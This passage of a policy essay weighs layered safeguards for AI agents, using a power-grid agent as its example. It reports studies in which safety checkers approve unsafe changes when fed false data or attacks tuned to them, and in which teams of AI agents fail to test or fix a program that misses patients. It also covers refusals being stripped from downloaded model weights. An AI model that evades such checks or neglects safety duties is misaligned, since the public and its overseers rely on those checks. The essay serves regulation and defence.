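Nancy Leveson, who had run the 27-program experiment with John Knight, objected that people who use the picture treat an accident as a row of falling dominoes. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, she complained that "independence of the barriers is assumed" and that the only underlying cause considered is a lack of barriers. In Leveson's view, accidents can also happen when every part works as designed but the parts interact dangerously, as MCAS and the pilots did on the 737 MAX. In such cases, there may be no broken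 barrier to repair. Other critics found the picture too static, or too vague about where holes come from.

Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, defends Reason's Swiss cheese model, in which slices represent safety barriers and holes represent their weaknesses. A falling domino knocks over the next one, whereas Reason expected the next slice to hold. Each hole is necessary for the accident, but no single hole is enough to cause it. Hopkins admits that real barriers often depend on one another but doesn't think the model is to blame.

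Hopkins is right about Reason's full theory, which traces holes to management decisions that can weaken several barriers at once. But the simplified picture leaves those decisions out and is easy to misread. In a 2005 survey that Larouzee and Le Coze describe, only 30% of health professionals familiar with the model recognised that a worker's mistake was one of the holes. A regulator who relied on the picture alone might count the barriers without checking whether a single budget cut had weakened them all.

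### AI agents that leave the checking to others

Unlike pumps, AI agents can know that other agents share their work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them less careful. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had 400 patient records to learn from. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

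In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmers, all based on the same model. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models and measured what share of sepsis cases the resulting program caught in 100 new patients. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's program scored about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, and about 5 and 1 points for the remaining two.

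The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they noticed it. Agents in teams often kept to their own part of the job, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Across the five models, the single agent's lead over the team shrank from 24 points to 4 when the researchers allowed for the differences in testing, noticing and fixing.

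Adding reviewers didn't reliably help. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a separate reviewer for each programmer, programmers who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They also told the reviewers to focus on the safety of the whole system. None of these closed the gap, and neither did telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, worked much better.

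| Arrangement | Gain in safety score over the ordinary team | Share of the gain explained by testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

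The written specification seems to have worked differently, by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the program.

The gaps were smaller, at 3 to 17 points, in a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other. Using the lead and the specification together brought four of the five models close to the single agent, but diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly than in the first task.

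All the models came from one company, and the agents were mostly sharing a job rather than guarding against one another's failures. The experiments with reviewers are the closest to layered safety, and they suggest that a developer who adds an AI reviewer to an AI agent may gain little unless one of them clearly has the duty and power to stop the work.

### People who approve what the machine suggests

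Lawmakers turn most readily to human approval as a layer of safety, but it can have the same weakness. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. All the radiologists could see the images for themselves, but the suggestions still changed many of their conclusions.

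Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined results from 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to improve performance when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. The result is a reason for caution about human approval when the reviewer can't judge the work well. But most of those experiments measured average accuracy, and a person who can only stop a dangerous action can still be useful even if they would do the task worse than the AI.

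Rare failures make the reviewer's job harder. Downer notes that watching a stable system for them takes an unrealistic tolerance for boredom and gives people little practice at stepping in. If an agent makes one dangerous payment in 100,000, a clerk who approves 200 a day will see one about every 500 working days. The company could help by slipping known bad payments into the queue to measure how many the clerk catches, and by requiring approval only for unusual or large payments, so the clerk has fewer to read.

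### Better layers or fewer

Supporters of defence in depth can accept all this and still argue for better layers that are tested often, fail independently, and each have somebody clearly in charge. Clear ownership has the most direct evidence, since a safety lead restored most of what Srinivasan's teams had lost. Simple arithmetic and long practice in aviation support frequent testing. Independence is harder to achieve, as the experiments with separately written programs showed.

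Some researchers studied organisations that do dangerous work but have few accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and concluded that redundancy was one reason for their success. *High reliability organizations* (2019) summarises their view that multiple independent channels can make a whole system highly reliable. Dulac and colleagues answer that these organisations have a lot of slack. Controllers keep aircraft far apart, so there is time to correct a mistake. These organisations' record is therefore weak evidence that redundancy would make an AI agent reliable when it can move money in seconds.

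Dulac and colleagues also disagree with Perrow, who concluded that some systems are too dangerous to build because every safeguard makes them more complex. They accept his criticism of redundancy but point out that engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, separate parts that don't need to interact, or use plugs that fit only the right socket. They think these methods usually protect better than backups and cost less.

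A single simple safeguard of this kind is often better for AI as well. If an agent only drafts emails, taking away its access to the payment system protects the money better than two filters and a clerk would. At a waterworks, a chlorine pump too small to deliver a dangerous dose prevents an overdose whatever the software does. Neither safeguard depends on anyone staying alert or gives an attacker a new tool.

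Developers can't always remove the danger without removing the benefit, though. A model that helps design vaccines needs information about viruses, and an agent that pays bills needs access to money. Layered safeguards are most useful for these systems. Even Dulac and colleagues would keep a ship's lifeboats, because they can help even if nobody predicted why the ship might sink.

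## How a duty for AI could be written and checked

Suppose a company runs the electricity network for a region of two million people. Its AI agent, built on a general-purpose language model, reads measurements from across the network and makes about 200 changes a day. The agent can open and close switches, adjust voltages, and change how much solar power each site may feed in. A bad change could overload a line and start a chain of disconnections that blacks out the region. The company has one safeguard, a program that simulates each change and blocks any that would push the network past its limits.

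Agents like this already exist as research prototypes. *TwinGridShield* (2026) lists three that can carry out actions on power systems, two of them with no explicit safety check on those actions. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven partners warned in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. The network company could ignore that advice without penalty.

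### Five ways to write the duty

| Form of duty | Draft wording | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Name the safeguards | "The company must simulate every change and obtain a person's approval." | Install both, whether or not they suit its network |
| Forbid reliance on one | "No single failure, including false data, may let the agent black out 100,000 people." | Find out what could defeat its simulation, and add protection that would still work |
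| Set a maximum failure rate | "No more than one unsafe change in 10,000 may take effect." | Stage tens of thousands of unsafe changes and count the misses |
| Require a safety case | "The company must justify, with evidence, its claim that the agent is safe enough." | Write the argument and defend it to the regulator |
| Require a published plan | "The company must publish a safety plan and follow it." | Keep whatever promises it chose to make |

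A duty written as a list of safeguards is the easiest to inspect. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes a control-room assistant with safeguards a law could name: a fixed list of permitted tools, a limit on the number of steps, and a person's approval before any action that changes something. But the network company could comply on paper by having one employee click "approve" 200 times a day and letting the simulation use the same data as the agent.

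That simulation might be worth very little if it relies on the same data as the AI agent. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, tested safety checks on a simulated network with 1,654 requests to let solar sites export more power. When Xia fed false data to the agent's side of the system, a checker that relied on the same data approved 95% of the unsafe requests. A checker that also used independent meter readings approved 3.1%. It also rejected 22% of the safe requests, though all the rejected ones were within 1% of the voltage limit. Either checker would satisfy a law that required "a simulation of every change."

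Xia also found that requiring a check may add less than improving it. AI agents that had the better checker as an optional tool used it in 93% to 100% of trials, so making it compulsory did not reduce violations. The remaining violations were unsafe changes that the checker missed. But when agents had to decide for themselves how to verify the data, misleading notes and faulty records led them to approve unsafe changes. A check outside their control blocked nearly all of these.

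A European Union regulation already requires companies that run high-voltage networks to keep power flows within limits even after losing any one line or generator on a list of possible failures. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion. The list must also include some cases where several parts fail from one cause, for example when bad weather makes such failures much more likely. Legislators could extend this duty to AI by adding "a wrong decision by an AI agent" and "false data from one source" to the list.

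The easiest way around such a ban is to add a second AI checker that reads the same data and call it a separate safeguard. The law could prevent this by adopting the definition in the American aircraft rules, under which failures count as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The network company would then have to prove that its two checkers don't share a weakness, rather than the regulator having to prove that they do.

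A maximum failure rate gives the company the most freedom, but the measured rate depends heavily on which unsafe changes the testers choose. The company could meet the requirement by testing only changes so obviously dangerous that any simulation would block them. Xia deliberately used requests close to the limit, where mistakes are more likely. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) makes the broader objection that a model's results on safety benchmarks don't show how it will perform in actual use.

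Even an honest test can leave out the conditions that matter most. Suppose one in 1,000 of the agent's changes is unsafe, or 73 a year, and the simulation misses one in 10,000 of those. An unsafe change will then take effect about once in 137 years. But if the measurements are false on just one day a year, and on that day the simulation misses 95% of unsafe changes, one will take effect about every five years. The company would have passed a test with accurate data and would then exceed the legal limit 27 times over. (Anyone who falsified the data would probably also try to make the agent propose more unsafe changes, so the true figure could be worse.)

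A safety case can deal with false data directly, because the company has to explain why the agent is safe. The company might claim that no single failure could black out 100,000 people, and argue that fixed limits prevent large changes, that the simulation blocks dangerous small ones, and that conventional protection equipment disconnects an overloaded line if the limits and the simulation both fail. A reviewer could then ask what happens to each step of the argument if the measurements are wrong. A company could still comply only on paper, by finishing the agent first and then paying someone to write a persuasive document about it.

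A duty to publish a plan is the easiest kind for a company to meet without making its AI safer. The company could promise that a committee will "review the agent's decisions regularly" and keep that promise just by holding meetings. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues from data protection law that policies for reviewing an AI's decisions can't be enough, and that technical limits must restrict what the AI can do. For the network agent, that could mean removing its access to the main switches.

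The five forms can also work together. The ban on single reliance is the best core for this agent because it applies even when the company's calculations are wrong. A safety case is a reasonable way to show compliance with the ban, and failure rates are useful for individual safeguards that testers can measure. The law could also name a few measures worth having in almost any design, such as complete records and a way to run the network without the AI.

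### What should trigger the duty

Legislators also have to decide which systems the duty covers. Every simple test includes some systems that don't need extra layers and leaves out some that do.

| Trigger | Wrongly includes | Wrongly excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: a mistake could black out 100,000 people | An agent whose suggestions engineers recheck from scratch | An agent sold to 40 networks of 50,000 people each, where one flaw could affect them all |
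| Autonomy and access: it can change settings without approval | An agent that dims street lights | An agent whose every change a bored employee approves |
| Measured capability: it passes a power engineering exam | A tutor for engineering students | A weak model that controls the main switches |
| Training compute: more than 10²⁶ operations | A huge model that writes the company newsletter | A small model trained only to operate switches |
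| Revenue: more than $500 million a year | A large company's billing chatbot | A start-up's agent that runs the whole region's network |
| Field of use: electricity supply | An agent that plans control-room holidays | An office assistant with a forgotten link to the control system |

For agents that act on physical systems, the best trigger combines severity with access. The duty would apply if the agent could cause serious harm before a person had a realistic chance to stop it. This would cover the agent with the bored employee but not the street lights. Somebody would have to examine each system, though, whereas an official can check a company's revenue in its accounts.

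Using field of use as a first screen could reduce that work. Every company that connects AI to electricity control would have to declare what the AI can change, and the regulator would examine only the systems with dangerous access. Compute and measured capability make more sense for general-purpose models that could help someone make a weapon, because that harm doesn't depend on what the owner has connected the model to.

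### Grades of duty

The network agent needs more protection if it can black out a city than if it can only black out a street. A graded duty might look like this.

| Worst plausible result | Duty |
|---|---|
| Bad advice that staff have time to check | Keep records |
| A few streets lose power for an hour | Have one tested safeguard |
| 100,000 people lose power | Don't rely on a single safeguard, and give at least one of them its own data |
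| The blackout spreads to other regions, or damages equipment that takes months to replace | The same, with the regulator's approval before use |

The European grid rule already makes allowances of this kind. A network company doesn't have to meet the N-1 criterion when the consequences of a failure would stay local, unless its government decides otherwise. It is also exempt during switching and while it prepares a remedy. An AI rule could similarly let the company run the agent on one safeguard for an hour while staff repair the other, provided the agent makes only small changes.

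Grades give companies a reason to divide a dangerous system into smaller pieces. The network company could split its agent into 40 copies, each responsible for 50,000 people, and claim that none could black out 100,000. The grade should therefore depend on the total harm that all the copies sharing a model or a source of data could cause.

### When a company may drop a layer

If a law never let companies remove safeguards, their systems would accumulate checks that are no longer useful but still cause false alarms. Removal is easiest to justify when the danger has gone. For example, if the network company permanently takes away the agent's access to the main switches, it no longer needs a check on how the agent uses them. Replacing a safeguard is also straightforward if tests of the whole system show that the new one stops everything the old one did.

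A company might also argue that a layer has become redundant because the others catch everything it catches. It could test this by having the layer record what it would have blocked without blocking anything. But with 73 unsafe changes a year, a layer that caught nothing extra for a whole year might still be the only protection against up to 4% of them. The company would have to add thousands of staged cases, including false data and deliberate attacks, before the regulator could confidently agree.

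Even then, the company should be able to restore the layer quickly. Dung and Mai suggest keeping some alignment methods in reserve in case conditions change, and a safeguard that staff can switch back on takes less work to restore than one they have to rebuild. A good safety record alone should not justify removing the layer, because the layer might be the reason for the record.

### Checking that layers fail separately

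An inspector could start by listing everything the safeguards share, including training data, live measurements, base model, supplier, staff, computers and administrator passwords. This would reveal obvious weaknesses with little effort. But using different teams or models doesn't prove that safeguards are independent, as the experiments with separately written programs showed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) also cites research in which models used as judges favoured models that resembled them, so a checker similar to the agent might be too lenient.

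How a safeguard uses its data matters as well as where the data comes from. Xia gave the same four independent meter readings to two checkers. One combined them with the false data to estimate the network's condition, and it approved 32% of unsafe requests. The other compared the readings directly with the safety limit and approved 8%. The two checkers rejected the same number of safe requests, and their data sources would have looked the same on an inspector's list.

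Inspectors should also test each layer with the others switched off, on a simulated copy of the network. This reveals safeguards that have stopped working unnoticed, but not how much each one adds to the rest. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, such as deleting a database. Extra rules lowered the miss rate of one rule-based check from 13.9% to 11.1%. But the complete set of checks stopped no more dangerous actions than before, because the other layers already caught everything the new rules caught.

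To find out what a combination is worth, testers have to count joint failures. Yang converts the count into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

Here P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' individual miss rates. Two AI judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions together missed 5.2%, so they counted as ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.3 layers. A check based on fixed rules missed 13.4% alone but only 1.3% when combined with one of the same judges, so that pair counted as about two layers. Choosing judges from different companies added little.

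This is good evidence for requiring safeguards of different kinds, but it has limits. Only seven dangerous actions got past both the rules and the judge, too few for Yang to conclude that the two fail independently. The rules missed 53% of a set of actions they weren't designed for, so a layer can be independent and still weak. Yang also found that five conclusions depended on whether referring an action to a human counted as stopping it. A regulator would have to decide this in advance, and count a referral as a success only if somebody is available to deal with it.

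None of Yang's tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks. In Xia's experiments, attacks designed for the better checker raised the share of unsafe requests that got past it from 3.1% to 20%. A joint-failure test for the network agent should therefore include attacks designed for its checks.

Records from real use can add to these tests. Whenever one safeguard blocks a change that another allowed, the company learns more about how the two overlap. The record of each change should include the data the agent read, each safeguard's decision, the name of anyone who approved the change, and what happened afterwards. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. A duty to keep such records might be worth having even if legislators rejected the rest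 of the proposal.

The records should also include the exact version of the model. When Yang requested one version of an AI judge, the provider supplied a different one for 50 of 112 batches of questions. If that happened to the network company, its earlier tests might no longer apply, and the company might not notice.

### What safety cases and audits can't yet prove

British nuclear regulators formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have used them for decades. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term but not enough of the method. Most AI safety cases justify releasing a finished system on the grounds that tests found nothing dangerous. Engineers consider an aircraft engine safe because of careful decisions throughout its design, with testing as only part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues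 warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

They want companies to start the safety case before development and keep it up to date until the system is retired. For the network agent, engineers would have to ask at the design stage whether it needs access to the main switches at all, when that access is still easy to remove. This approach is better, but nobody can yet inspect a language model closely enough to prove how it will respond to a situation that testers never tried. The strongest parts of the network company's case would therefore concern the equipment around the model, such as fixed limits on each change.

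An outside auditor could check whether the case matches reality. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level for leading AI in general, and the next level up as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

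Audit results can also become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. An annual certificate for the network agent could be out of date for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. The certificate might apply to one version of the model, a fixed list of switches and named data sources. The company would need a new review if it connected the agent to another substation, covering that change.

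Auditors need to be independent of the company, just as safeguards need to be independent of one another. An auditor who depends on a client's fees has a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They would also let auditors choose their own tests. This matters for the network agent because a company that picks the test cases can leave out those with false data.

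### Models whose weights are public

If the network company downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, it can still add a simulation, fixed limits and human approval. Public weights also have some safety advantages, because the company decides when the model changes, so a supplier can't replace it unnoticed, and the agent can run without an internet connection. A ban on relying on a single layer would work as usual, with the network company responsible for the layers.

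An attacker can download the same model, retrain it to remove its refusals, and use it to plan an attack on the network. The downloaded copy keeps only the protections that came from training, and since retraining might defeat them all, a strict definition could count them as one layer. Under that definition, a ban on relying on a single safeguard would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model dangerous enough to fall under the duty.

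Such a ban might be right for a model that gave attackers a large new advantage. It would be much harder to justify for one that added little to what people could already download, and researchers and small companies would lose a tool they can study and adapt. Legislators should make that choice openly instead of leaving a court to interpret the word "layer". One workable compromise would be to require developers to have people try to strip out a model's protections before publication, and to allow publication only if the stripped model adds little danger.

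Defences at the target would still matter, because no law can recall copies that people have already downloaded. Lawmakers would have to write the network company's duties on the assumption that attackers have capable AI without safeguards.

### Products from several companies

The network agent might combine the work of four companies. One trains the language model, another turns it into an agent, a third supplies measurements from solar equipment, and the network company connects the parts. Each company might have one safeguard and assume the others provide the rest. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in solar equipment and online services from three major suppliers. A weakness at the measurement company could therefore mislead both the agent and its checker.

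The network company should carry the main duty, since it decides what the agent can control and only it can test the complete system. But it needs help from its suppliers. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise such companies to negotiate contracts that require suppliers to explain how their products use AI, report any sign that the AI can take inappropriate action, and let the customer switch AI features off. A regional network company may have too little bargaining power to get these terms from a giant developer, so the law itself should require suppliers to share this information.

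*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason not to regulate only the last company in the chain. It models mathematically a general-purpose developer and a company that adapts its technology. In the model, weak safety standards that apply only to the adapting company can backfire. For example, the developer might spend less on safety because the law obliges its customer to make up the difference. Suitable standards for both companies can leave both better off than no regulation, since each knows that the other will meet its standard. These results depend on the model's assumptions, and nobody has tested them on real AI companies.

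If something still goes wrong, a court may struggle to decide who is responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical systems can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the action. It proposes an official registry that ties every agent to a person or company, though this remains untested. A simpler rule could meet part of the same need by requiring all four companies to sign a document before the network company switched the agent on, stating who maintains each safeguard and who has the authority to stop the agent.

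### Who prefers which approach

People tend to favour the form of duty that suits their role. Network security specialists agree on a set of good practices, so they can write detailed lists, as the European code does for protecting model weights. Nuclear and aircraft regulators forbid reliance on a single protection because they have seen calculations turn out wrong. Industry groups such as the Nuclear Energy Institute prefer rules about results, which let companies find cheaper solutions. Google DeepMind has adopted safety cases in its own policy. Legislators in California and New York chose published plans, which require less technical judgement from officials.

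Liability for harm is an alternative to all five. The idea has support in Europe, although the Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability. Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute, interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), named several members of the European Parliament who see gaps in the present rules. One of them, Brando Benifei, discussed the case for new liability legislation. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, says the AI Act already covers the risks from autonomous agents. Most of this debate is about adding liability to the Act rather than replacing the Act.

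US courts may start to define adequate safeguards without a new law. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. A ruling could influence every developer, but it might take years.

Liability can also fail to get a worthwhile safeguard built, because bankruptcy caps what owners can lose. Suppose a regional blackout would cost $1 billion and has a one in 500 chance of happening each year, and the network company is worth $400 million. The expected damage is $2 million a year, but the owners' expected loss is only $800,000. If a second safeguard cost $1 million a year and removed almost all the risk, it would save the region more than it cost, but the owners would spend more on it than they could expect to save.

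Compulsory insurance could correct this. An insurer liable for the full $1 billion would charge at least $2 million a year without the second safeguard and much less with it, so the company would save money by installing it. But the insurer would first have to estimate the one-in-500 chance, and it has no long record of AI accidents to work from. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability, which applies even when a company has taken care, could discourage the use of agents altogether if companies can't insure against it.

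Brundage and colleagues would use insurance and government contracts to encourage audits. They recommend that governments quickly decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and that public bodies buy only from leading AI companies with explicit cover for those risks. A publicly owned network company could adopt this purchasing condition without waiting for legislation. The condition would not affect a developer that didn't need public customers.

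Voluntary standards are the quickest to write and revise. Sam Altman's remark that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation reflects a preference for them. They suit harms that companies have their own reasons to prevent. The network company would probably follow a good standard on preventing brief local power cuts, because each one brings complaints and repair bills. It has a much weaker reason to pay for protection against a regional blackout, which may never happen and would cause more damage than the company could afford to compensate.
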